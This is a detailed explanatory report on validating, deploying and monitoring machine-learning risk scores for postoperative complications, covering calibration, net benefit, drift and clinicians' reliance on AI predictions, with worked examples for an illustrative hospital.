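*Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (Nishino, Mase and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 35,702 adults at three Japanese hospitals, 10.9% of whom had a major complication within 30 days. The researchers built models on data from two hospitals, tested them on the third, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site.

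Ranking carried over reasonably well. The AUROC was 0.784 to 0.791 for models that used only facts known before surgery. It was 0.810 to 0.817 for models that added data from the operation and the first six hours after it. (A hospital that wants a score at the preoperative clinic should look at the lower figures.)

Calibration carried over less well. Overall, the models with the added data overestimated risk, and their predictions were too extreme. At the smallest hospital, two of these models were nearly well calibrated, while the third, a logistic regression, gave predictions that were too close together. A hospital similar to these three could therefore expect such a model to rank patients usefully by risk, but it would need to check the predicted percentages and probably correct them.

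The cross-site test does not show how the models would perform in a community hospital or another country, because all three sites are tertiary hospitals in one academic network with the same payment system. The researchers also left out emergency and cardiovascular surgery, and no clinician saw a score, so the study provides no evidence about how the scores would affect care. The results also do not apply equally to every complication. Infection, defined as at least 72 hours of non-preventive antibiotics, affected 3,473 of the 3,884 patients with a complication. When the researchers refitted one of the models to the other complications alone, its calibration slope was 0.595, which means its predictions were much too extreme.

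In a separate test, Nishino and colleagues fitted models to patients from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on later patients at the same three hospitals, treated from January 2024 to March 2025. The models with the added data had calibration slopes between 1.00 and 1.05. This is encouraging for local recalibration, because probabilities fitted to these hospitals' own patients stayed accurate for the next 15 months.

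### Running the model on past records

For the first stage, an analyst at the fictional hospital takes two years of records and runs the exact version of the model that the vendor will install, using only the values that were on file at the clinic visit. The analyst uses the first year to check whether the model needs recalibrating, and the second to test the corrected version on patients whose records were not used in the correction. The analyst measures the AUROC, compares predicted with observed complications overall and within each risk band, and counts the patients above the 20% threshold.

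The number of events limits what such a test can show. About 19 times in 20, chance alone will move the count by no more than about 20% in either direction with 100 complications, 10% with 400, and 6% with 1,000. A sensible minimum is 100 events for the overall comparison and about 100 in each band of risk that matters to a decision. The fictional hospital, with 1,000 complications a year, has more than enough. A hospital with 1,000 operations and 100 complications a year would need several years of records to have enough in each band. Its care may have changed in that time, so it may do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

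The analyst should also report what share of flagged patients went on to have the event, because this share can be low even when the AUROC is high. In *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026) tested models on 97,532 operations in a Florida network. Their model for death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.95, yet only 4% of the patients it flagged died. Deaths were rare (under 1%) and the threshold for flagging was low, so most flags were bound to be false alarms. So many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag prompts someone to look again at the blood results, but not if it reserves an intensive care bed.

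The fictional hospital stops here if, after recalibration, the number of complications in the second year still differs from the predicted number by more than 20%. It also stops if the model does no better than the hospital's current method. That comparison requires a measure of how useful the flags are.

### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the flags that were right and the flags that were wrong into one number:

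net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have a complication, FP (false positives) is the number of flagged patients who don't, n is the total number of patients, flagged or not, and t is the threshold. The last term sets the penalty for each false positive. At a threshold of 20%, it is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so four unnecessary reviews cancel out the benefit of one useful review.

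The fictional hospital flags 1,500 of its 10,000 patients. Suppose 450 of the flagged patients have a complication and 1,050 do not. The net benefit is 0.045 − 0.105 × 0.25, or about 0.019. This is equivalent to finding about 190 patients with complications per 10,000 operations with no false alarms.

If only 225 of the 1,500 have a complication, the net benefit is 0.0225 − 0.1275 × 0.25, or about −0.009. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the hospital would do better without the model. Flagging everybody would be worse, at −0.125.

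The result depends on whether the threshold reflects how many unnecessary reviews the hospital would accept to reach one patient who needs a review. If the anaesthetists would accept nine, each taking 20 minutes, the threshold should be 10%. Clinicians and managers should agree on the threshold before they see the results.

Net benefit also counts every correctly flagged patient as a success, even if the review doesn't help. Nishino and colleagues found that, at every threshold from 1% to 30%, their models had a higher net benefit than flagging nobody. But they called the analysis exploratory because no single action suits every complication included in their outcome, and they did not recommend a threshold.

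### Comparing the model with a simpler method

The Hypotension Prediction Index, a product from Edwards Lifesciences, shows why hospitals should compare a model with a simpler method. The index analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave during an operation to predict hypotension, meaning a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. It gives a number from 0 to 100, with an alarm at 85. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

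An anaesthetist can already see the current blood pressure, however, and a patient at 70 mmHg is closer to the hypotension threshold of 65 than a patient at 90. *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) compared the index with the current pressure in 100 patients. An ordinary alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the AUROC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for the current pressure.

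Critics trace the problem to how the developers selected their data. According to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, the developers used knowledge of the outcome to choose the training examples, so the model learned mainly that current pressure matters and its performance looked better than it was. In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*, Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024), some of whom are Edwards employees, acknowledge that the original validation also excluded a "grey zone" of uncertain data. Excluding the hardest cases makes almost any model look more accurate than it is.

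The index looks better when tested through the pop-up alerts that clinicians normally see, which appear only after the index has stayed at 85 or more for 40 seconds. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) found that hypotension followed 56% of these pop-ups, compared with 20% to 32% of simple pressure alerts set between 70 and 75 mmHg. Fewer false alarms would help in a busy theatre. But the difference largely disappeared when the researchers required the pressure alert to last 40 seconds too. The advantage seems to come from the waiting time, which a hospital could in principle add to an ordinary alarm.

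Trials have also found less hypotension when anaesthetists used the index. The meta-analysis pooled nine such studies, with 364 patients in each group. These studies compared the index with usual care, so they do not show whether a pressure alarm with an equally strict treatment plan would have worked as well. In one trial of 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, the index-guided group had less hypotension but more high blood pressure, and received more of a drug that raises blood pressure.

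Evidence of benefit to patients is weaker. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients whose care was guided by the index and 7.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not record blood pressures during surgery or whether staff followed the alerts, so the trial can't show which step between alert and benefit failed. Another trial, PRETREAT, set higher blood pressure targets for patients with a higher predicted risk of hypotension. This did not improve outcomes either, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025).

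On present evidence, the index adds little to the current pressure as a predictor. It is less clear whether the full product improves care, and Rellum and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown the delayed pressure alarm to be clinically equivalent. In *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, Mulder, Florax and colleagues describe a randomised trial that compares the two alarms. Until the results are available, a hospital could set its existing monitors to alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg and ask the vendor what extra benefit it would get for the licence fee.

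Hospitals still need this comparison, however much research exists on the index. In *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues found 19 prospective studies of surgical prediction. Eleven concerned the index, and most of those had funding from its manufacturer.

Hospitals should also compare a complication score with a simpler method, such as an anaesthetist's grading of the patient's general health, a free calculator like SORT, or a plain logistic regression fitted to the hospital's own records. *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction in Colorectal Surgery* (Xu, Deslarzes and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on 1,381 patients in Lausanne, and logistic regression did best for six of seven outcomes.

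Suppose anaesthetists at the fictional hospital already review 1,500 patients a year, selected by a rule based on general health and type of operation, and 400 of those patients go on to have a complication. The rule's net benefit is about 0.013, compared with 0.019 for the model. With the same number of reviews, the model would identify 450 patients who go on to have a complication, 50 more than the rule. The hospital can weigh that gain against the price of the software. If it compared the model with no method instead, it would count all 450 patients as the model's gain.

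### Patient groups and procedures

A model can predict the right total number of complications while underestimating the risk for one group of patients and overestimating it for another. Suppose the hospital has 500 patients a year whose first language is not the local one. The model predicts that 35 of them will have complications, but 50 do. If it also slightly overestimates the risk for the other 9,500 patients, the total can still be correct. But it would flag too few of the 500, perhaps because their medical histories are less complete.

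The analyst should therefore repeat the main comparisons by sex, age, ethnic group, type of procedure and route of admission. The most useful figure is often the share of patients with complications who had been above the threshold, since it shows in which groups the model misses the most complications. Ren and colleagues found weaker predictions for patients transferred from other facilities, those who had low-acuity procedures with intensive monitoring, and those with severely abnormal physiology before surgery. If a hospital receives many transfers, a breakdown by age and sex alone could hide the weaker predictions for those patients.

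Some differences between groups can arise without a fault in the model. If complications are more common in one group, a larger share of the model's flags in that group will be correct, even if the model treats everyone consistently. An analyst who checks 20 groups should also expect about one to look unusual by chance, and should therefore check any surprising result again in later data.

Small groups limit how well the hospital can test the model. The 500 patients would need two years to produce 100 events. If the hospital performs 60 oesophagectomies (removals of the gullet) a year and 20 patients have complications, chance can shift the annual count by more than 40% in either direction, which is too much to test the score well for these patients, however the data are analysed. The hospital can take the procedure out of the use statement and have an anaesthetist review all 60 patients.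 It can do the same for a larger group if the model underestimates the group's risk by more than a quarter, stopping the launch for that group and reviewing all its patients, whether or not the model flags them.

### Silent running

Past records are more complete and accurate than live ones because, by the time an analyst extracts them, staff have corrected errors, late results have arrived and coders have finished their work. Running the model silently tests it on the data available three weeks before an operation.

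Rellum and colleagues kept the index's values from clinicians, so nobody's reaction to an alert could affect the comparison. But they calculated the values afterwards from recorded data, so they did not test whether a score reaches the right chart on time. The hospital has to connect the model to its live system to test that.

Three months of silent running at the fictional hospital covers about 2,500 operations, 375 patients above the threshold and 250 complications. That is enough to compare the predicted and observed numbers of complications to within about 12%. Full results take about four months, because each patient's outcome is known only 30 days after surgery.

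Technical faults show up much sooner. Each week, the IT team can count the patients without a score, the blank inputs and the patients who scored above the threshold. It can also rerun the model on the same patients a month later. If many scores change, some inputs were missing or wrong at the time of the decision.

The hospital might stop silent running if more than 5% of eligible patients have no score by the deadline, or if the number of patients above the threshold over three months falls outside the range that chance would explain, about 320 to 430. It might also stop if complications differ from the prediction by more than 20%. After a correction, silent running starts again from the beginning, because results from the faulty version do not count. Silent running is the last stage at which the hospital can measure the model's accuracy before clinicians' use of the score affects outcomes.

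### Limited launch

In the third stage, one of the hospital's five preoperative clinics starts to see the scores. In three months, the clinic can expect about 75 flags and 22 complications, far too few to show whether patients do better. A trial would need about 850 flagged patients in each group to detect a fall in their complication rate from 30% to 24%. That is 1,700 patients in all, more than the whole hospital flags in a year.

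What the launch can test is whether the process works. The hospital can record how many flagged patients had their review within five working days, how long the reviews took and what changed as a result. It can also count cancellations and postponements, and compare the number of high-risk patients having surgery with the number before the launch. (Tests of how clinicians respond to faulty predictions need a separate design.)

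Some results should stop the launch without any statistical argument, such as a cancellation justified only by the score or a score attached to the wrong patient. Other results need a numerical limit. If fewer than 80% of reviews happen on time, the hospital should not extend the flags to four more clinics, because the anaesthetists cannot keep up with the first clinic. If nine out of ten reviews change nothing, the threshold may be too low, or the review may add little to the usual clinic visit. The hospital should find out which before it spends 500 hours a year on reviews.

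### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in patients, care, coding or data systems. It can happen slowly, as when surgical care improves, or suddenly, as when a laboratory changes the units of a blood test. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review, reports that SORT's calibration drifted towards overprediction.

A control chart helps distinguish drift from chance. The hospital calculates how many events it expects and draws limits three standard deviations above and below that number. If nothing has changed, a count falls outside these limits about 3 times in 1,000. With limits at two standard deviations, this would happen about once in 20 times, and a hospital that checks 20 charts each month would investigate an average of about one false alarm a month.

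After the full launch, the fictional hospital flags about 125 patients a month and expects 30% of them, or 37.5, to have a complication. The standard deviation is √(125 × 0.3 × 0.7), about 5.1, so the monthly limits, three standard deviations either side of 37.5, are about 22 and 53.

If the true rate falls to 20%, an average month will have 25 complications, which is within the limits. About seven months in ten will look normal, even though patients are having a third fewer complications than expected.

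Over a quarter, the hospital flags 375 patients and expects 112.5 complications, with a standard deviation of about 8.9 and a lower limit of about 86. At the new rate, only 75 occur, which is clearly below the limit. Chance variation grows more slowly than the count, so a longer period makes the same fall in the rate easier to detect.

Because outcomes require 30 days of follow-up and time for coding, a problem that begins in January may not appear on the chart until May. The hospital therefore also needs weekly checks of measures that don't depend on outcomes, such as the number of flags, the average score and the share of blank inputs. If the flags jump from 30 a week to 70, somebody should investigate the data right away rather than wait for the complication figures.

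### When successful prevention looks like an error

A fall in the complication rate from 30% to 20% may mean that the reviews prevented a third of the expected complications, which would make an accurate model seem to overestimate risk.

Patients without a flag help to distinguish the explanations. In a normal quarter the fictional hospital expects about 137 complications among them, with limits of about 104 and 171. Suppose the number of flags has not changed:

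| What happened | Complications in flagged patients | Complications in unflagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (expected figures) | 113 | 137 |
| Reviews prevented a third of complications | 75 | 137 |
| Coders began to miss a third of complications | 75 | 92 |
| The model began to flag the wrong patients | 75 | 175 |

Real data are harder to interpret because several things can happen at once. A general improvement in care, for example, would lower both columns much as missed coding does. Someone should read a sample of charts to see whether complications really fell. It also helps to check whether flagged patients received more treatment than before, and what happened to those who missed their review. The outcomes of patients who missed their review are weak evidence, since these patients may differ in other ways.

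At predicted risks above 50%, Ren and colleagues' models overestimated both the risk of death and the need for mechanical ventilation. They suggest that clinicians' vigilance may be the reason. That may be right, but ordinary miscalibration would produce the same pattern.

The distinction matters because recalibration can undo the benefit. If the hospital adjusted its scores to match the new 20% rate, nearly everyone who used to score between 20% and 30% would drop below the threshold. They would lose their reviews, and the complications those reviews had prevented would return. When prevention is the likely cause, the hospital should leave the model unchanged and record the reason. To estimate risk without the reviews, it can keep using the results from silent running, though these will become outdated. Introducing any future change in one clinic at a time, in random order, is more reliable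 because some patients still receive the old process for comparison.

### Rules for recalibrating, suspending and retiring a model

The fictional hospital writes its rules before the full launch. It chooses the numbers itself, and a hospital with rarer events would need longer periods.

The hospital **recalibrates** when the model still ranks patients well but observed complications differ from the prediction by more than 20%, with at least 100 complications expected. Before recalibrating, the hospital rules out data faults, changes in coding and successful prevention as causes of the difference. The simplest correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged and needs the least data. If the predictions are also too extreme or too close together, the analyst has to adjust their spread, which needs more data. The hospital then tests the new version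 on past records and in a short silent run, and recounts the flags before anyone sees them.

The hospital **suspends** the model on the same day if scores reach the wrong charts, an essential input disappears, the weekly number of flags doubles without explanation, or a serious incident report points to the score. The named owner can suspend the model alone but needs the committee's agreement to switch the scores back on. During a suspension, the model returns to silent running, and anaesthetists go back to the earlier rule based on general health and type of operation. Without that fallback, the owner might hesitate to suspend a faulty model because doing so would leave patients with no reviews.

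The hospital **retires** the model if a year's data show that it has no more net benefit than the simpler rule, or if a second recalibration within a year fails. Reviewing flagged patients can prevent the outcomes the model predicted, which makes its predictions look wrong. In the yearly comparison, the analyst therefore applies both methods to the same patients and checks that this effect doesn't explain a poor result for the model. The hospital also retires the model if the vendor will no longer explain its updates, or if nobody has time to act on the flags. The IT team then removes the score from charts, work lists and nightly reports, and tells the staff who used it what to use instead.

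## How surgeons and anaesthetists respond to predictions

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy without showing clinicians its scores, but whether those scores improve care depends on how surgeons and anaesthetists respond to them. Researchers have studied these responses far less than accuracy. The most direct evidence comes from a hospital in St. Louis, where predictions changed clinicians' judgements but did not clearly improve them.

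### The Periop ORACLE trial

Barnes-Jewish Hospital had a telemedicine unit in which anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists followed operations remotely. Early in an operation, one of them read the patient's records and rated the risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury within a week, each on a five-point scale from very low to very high. In the Periop ORACLE trial, software randomly selected half of these reviews to include a model's predictions. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that gave each risk as a percentage and listed the facts that contributed most to it.

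The models had done well on past records, with an AUROC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury. When planning the trial, the investigators assumed that clinicians who saw the predictions would rank patients about as well as a model does. They set 0.07 as the smallest gain in AUROC that would matter clinically.

The gains were smaller than that. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) gives the results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians:

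| Measure | Without predictions | With predictions | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Clinicians' AUROC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Clinicians' AUROC for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

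Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model and an anaesthetist at the fictional hospital each put 20 of the same 100 patients in a high-risk group. If the anaesthetist had picked her 20 at random, their groupings would match for about 68 patients (4 high-risk and 64 others). If the groupings match for 84, that is 16 more than expected by chance, or half of the possible 32, so kappa is 0.5. If they match for 92, kappa is 0.75. A weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight, so "very low" against "very high" counts for more than "low" against "average".

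Clinicians don't agree perfectly with each other either. *GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* cites earlier studies of how clinicians grade a patient's general health before surgery. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.61 between grades given in the preoperative clinic and in theatre, and 0.53 between surgeons and anaesthesiologists. Periop ORACLE used a different scale, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that clinicians who didn't see the model's predictions agreed with it about as well as they agree with colleagues, and that those who saw the predictions agreed with the model more closely than clinicians agree with each other.

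### Why closer agreement is a warning but not proof

The clinicians' risk judgements clearly moved towards the model's predictions. An administrator who tracked only agreement with the model would have called the launch a success, although there was only weak evidence that anyone judged risk better. Clinicians who move towards an accurate score might also move towards a faulty one.

Greater agreement with a model doesn't prove over-reliance. If an anaesthetist and a model disagree about 20 of 100 patients, and she changes her mind about 10 of them after seeing the model's scores, agreement rises from 80 patients to 90. But if five of those changes correct an error and five introduce one, her accuracy stays the same. The five new errors may be over-reliance, if the records held good reasons for her first view. The hospital bought the model to get corrections like the other five. She may also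 have under-relied on the model for some of the 10 patients on whom she kept her first view.

Another, more innocent explanation is that clinicians may tend to rate every patient one step too high, then move them all down a step after seeing the model's percentages. Their estimates would improve and agree more with the model's, but this trial's main measure, the AUROC, would stay the same because the order of the patients wouldn't change.

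The published conclusion that machine-learning assistance did not improve clinicians' performance is stronger than the data support. The confidence interval for the improvement in predicting kidney injury runs from slightly below zero to 0.091, so it includes the 0.07 that the investigators had said would matter. Only 98 patients died, and the interval for predicting death is wide enough to include either a useful gain or an equally large loss. *Effect of Machine Learning on Anaesthesiology Clinician Prediction of Postoperative Complications*, the preprint of the same trial, more carefully reports that the models influenced the clinicians' predictions and that performance did not differ significantly.

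Rohatgi and Mathur (2026), in *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, say instead that the models failed to help because clinicians anchored to their own predictions. This is hard to reconcile with a rise in kappa from 0.54 to 0.79, though clinicians may have kept their own view in the cases where the model could have helped most. The assisted clinicians' 0.734 was still lower than the models' 0.90 on past records, possibly because the models did worse on live patients, the five-point scale discarded detail, or clinicians rejected good predictions.

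To tell these explanations apart, researchers need each clinician's judgement before and after the score appears. Periop ORACLE asked clinicians only afterwards whether the display had changed their opinion, and people are poor at recalling what they thought before they saw an answer. The setting also matters, because these clinicians worked from records, as the model did, whereas a surgeon who has examined the patient has more evidence to weigh against a score.

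### What TECTONICS tested

Periop ORACLE was a small part of TECTONICS, a trial that tested whether the telemedicine unit improved patients' outcomes. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 71,927 patients who had surgery between July 2019 and January 2023. The trial randomly assigned operating rooms to receive either advice from the unit or usual care.

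The advice made no detectable difference. In both groups, 1.8% of patients died within 30 days and 3.2% had respiratory failure. Kidney injury affected 7.0% of patients in the telemedicine group and 7.1% in the other group, and the rates of delirium in intensive care were 32.6% and 32.1% respectively.

Machine learning had only a supporting part in this trial, so the result is weak evidence against AI predictions. The unit's staff could open a web page of predicted risks to help them choose which patients to review and to convey a patient's risk to the team in theatre. The anaesthesiologist on duty chose the patients, and the alerts came from live monitoring data. The abstract of an early preprint listed machine-learning forecasting, along with case reviews and alerts, as a basis for the unit's advice. A later version dropped it, and the published abstract mentions only reviews and alerts,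 though machine learning remains a keyword. The later wording describes the trial more fairly. In Periop ORACLE, half of the reviews also took place without the predictions, by design.

The predictions could also affect care only indirectly, through advice from staff in a remote unit. The staff reviewed about a third of the telemedicine group (11,812 of 35,302) and sent alerts about 2,044 patients. In a random sample of cases where they contacted the theatre, the team there followed their advice about half the time. The hospital was a teaching centre whose preoperative clinic had already seen about 90% of the patients, so a remote adviser had less to add.

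TECTONICS therefore provides little evidence about how clinicians respond to a score, and is more useful as a caution about staffing. If the fictional hospital sent its complication scores to a central office that messages busy anaesthetists, it would be copying an arrangement that showed no benefit in a very large trial.

### Estimates move more easily than decisions to operate

In Periop ORACLE the clinicians only had to rate a risk. Surgeons also have to decide what to do about it, and a trial from about a decade ago separated the two. *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* describes how researchers gave a national sample of US surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. A control group of 384 surgeons read the cases alone, and another 395 also saw the output of a risk calculator. Each surgeon estimated the chance that an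 operation would lead to serious complications or death:

| Case | Calculator | Surgeons without the calculator | Surgeons shown the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesenteric ischaemia (loss of blood supply to the bowel) | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% |

On average, surgeons who saw the calculator's figure gave estimates closer to it than surgeons who did not. The gap between the surgeons' average and the calculator's figure was smaller by a little over a third in the bleeding case and by just over half for ischaemia and appendicitis. For bowel obstruction, the gap disappeared. Estimates also varied less among surgeons who saw the calculator.

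The researchers call the new estimates more accurate, but "accurate" here means close to the calculator's estimates, because the published comparison included no real outcomes for the cases. If the calculator had been wrong about a patient, moving closer to its estimate would have been a mistake.

The surgeons' average willingness to operate was the same in both groups, at 3.7 on a five-point scale. This could equally reflect under-reliance or good judgement. Bowel that has lost its blood supply is often fatal without treatment, so a surgeon may sensibly recommend operating whether the risk of surgery is 65% or 44%. The average also covers four different cases, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

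A later trial with urologists had a similar result. *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* reports how 333 urologists responded to six cancer cases in 2022. In each case, surgery was a reasonable option but not the only one. Some urologists saw the risks as a chart, some saw them as numbers, and the rest saw neither. Support for surgery ranged from 19% to 69% across the cases, with no significant difference between the groups. In some cases, though, the groups chose different services before surgery, such as a heart or lung check.

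*Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, a follow-up to that trial, suggests that surgeons act more on the gist of a case, meaning their overall impression of the danger and the alternatives, than on a numerical risk estimate. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the surgeons' impressions are wrong.

These trials give administrators reason to shift some of their concern about refused operations from surgeons to the hospital's own rules. Surgeons who see a risk figure seem to keep their recommendation and perhaps change the preparation, which is how the fictional hospital wants them to use its complication score. A hospital rule that cancels operations above a threshold would change decisions that the score alone might not have changed.

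That reassurance has limits. In all four cases of the older trial, the calculator's risk estimate was below the surgeons' own average, so the trial tested how surgeons respond to a lower risk than they expected, but not whether an unexpectedly high one would deter them from operating. Surgeons reading a written case also don't have to worry about a real death, or about how it would look in their department's figures.

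### Surgeons' intuition and what it implies for overrides

The accuracy of surgeons' own predictions matters if they sometimes set a score aside. Periop Leader's *Prognostic value of preop surgeon intuition vs ACS-NSQIP risk calculator* (2023) summarises a study from Boston that compared 216 assessments by surgeons with the American College of Surgeons' calculator. The surgeons' intuition about complications had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the calculator. Experienced surgeons did better than residents. A model that combined intuition with the calculator did no better than the calculator alone.

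If a hospital's surgeons always replaced the score with their own impression, then on these figures they would rank 70 in 100 pairs of patients correctly instead of 83. Routinely overriding the score on a general feeling would therefore tend to make the predictions worse.

An override for a specific reason is different because it concerns one patient and often rests on a fact the model lacks, such as chest pain that began yesterday. If surgeons knew such a fact about 3 of the 216 patients, it would hardly change the AUROC, however important it was for those three. The study gives a hospital good reason to ask surgeons what information they have that the model lacks, but not to forbid overrides. It also suggests that a resident who wants to dismiss a high score should talk to a senior colleague first.

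Surgeons have done better in other comparisons. In one group of 150 emergency patients, they ranked the risk of death about as well as POTTER, an AI calculator for emergency surgery (0.843 against 0.848), although ACS Brief's *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025) describes POTTER as better than surgeons at predicting outcomes. A systematic review of 34 studies found that calculators usually predicted better than surgeons, but that tools combining a surgeon's judgement with a score did best. Whether judgement adds anything seems to depend on the operation, the outcome and the calculator. A hospital can check this on its own patients if its anaesthetists record a grade before they see the score.

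### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Neither Periop ORACLE nor the vignette trials deliberately included wrong predictions, so they can't show how often clinicians would notice one. The best-known experiments that did include them come from radiology and general medicine, and most predate 2025.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. They had to assign each mammogram a standard category of suspicion for cancer. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment in detail.

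When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the ratings right. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and even very experienced ones only 45.5%.

These figures are not estimates of what happens in a working clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers. Rarer errors would give clinicians fewer chances to be misled, but they might also make each error harder to spot, because a reader who has seen 500 sensible outputs has little reason to doubt the next one. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

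The absence of a warning can also mislead clinicians. Sánchez describes a study in which 10 readers from the UK's breast screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high number of errors, but it is the closest measurement of what could happen to surgical patients who are getting worse but whom the AI has not flagged.

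In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested how biased models affect clinicians' diagnoses and whether explanations make the bias easier to notice. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11.

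Some clinicians also saw an image that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind the model's answer. For the biased model, the highlighted areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have revealed the fault. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the small difference from the 11-point fall without the images could easily be due to chance. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a list of contributing factors, like the one on the Periop ORACLE display, to protect against a faulty score until someone has tested whether it does.

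Human advice may cause the same problem. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Later experiments closer to surgery

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes two more recent experiments. In the first, Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to assess 200 cases of possible injury to the knee's anterior cruciate ligament. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors.

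With the AI, errors fell from about 13 in 100 assessments to fewer than 4, of which just under 2 came from automation bias. The AI prevented many more errors than it caused. But clinicians at every level of expertise made these new errors, and the lower average does not help patients whose correct diagnosis was changed to a wrong one.

In the second experiment, Leon and colleagues had senior cardiac surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 complex cases. After seeing expert reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way, so their first ratings had more often been too generous than too harsh. Leivaditis and colleagues call this the first direct evidence from heart and chest surgery on how clinicians and AI interact.

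Neither experiment used a surgical risk score. The knee study concerned a diagnosis, and the cardiac study concerned written reasoning, which can be more persuasive than a bare percentage. This literature has no reliable figure for how often surgeons catch a faulty complication score.

### What carries over to surgical risk scores

In both Periop ORACLE and the older vignette trial, surgeons and anaesthetists moved their risk estimates towards the numbers they saw, and radiologists and hospital physicians did much the same with diagnoses. Surgeons and anaesthetists would probably also move their estimates towards a wrong number, since there is no obvious reason why they would respond differently to it.

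The size of the effect does not carry over to surgical risk scores. A mammogram has a correct reading, and a radiologist can test a suggestion by looking at the image again, but a surgeon can't check a 25% risk of a complication this way. Even if the patient recovers without trouble, the score may have been right. Surgeons therefore get little feedback from individual cases on whether a score is reliable, which could make a faulty score harder to detect than a faulty reading.

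Other differences support the opposite conclusion. The surgeon has usually met the patient and has an independent view. At the fictional hospital, an anaesthetist who accepts a score that is too high loses only the time spent on an unnecessary review. Accepting a score that is too low is more dangerous, because the patient gets no review and nothing prompts anyone to look again.

### Where over-reliance is most likely

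The clearest measured difference is between experienced and inexperienced staff. The mammography results show it, and so does *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

Experts may benefit less than non-experts from correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors used AI advice when looking for early cancer in the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. After correct advice, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct an error, and experts were more likely to abandon a correct view. Junior doctors may need protection from falsely low scores, while consultants may need a reason to read the scores at all.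 This evidence comes from image-reading tasks, so the pattern among surgeons may differ.

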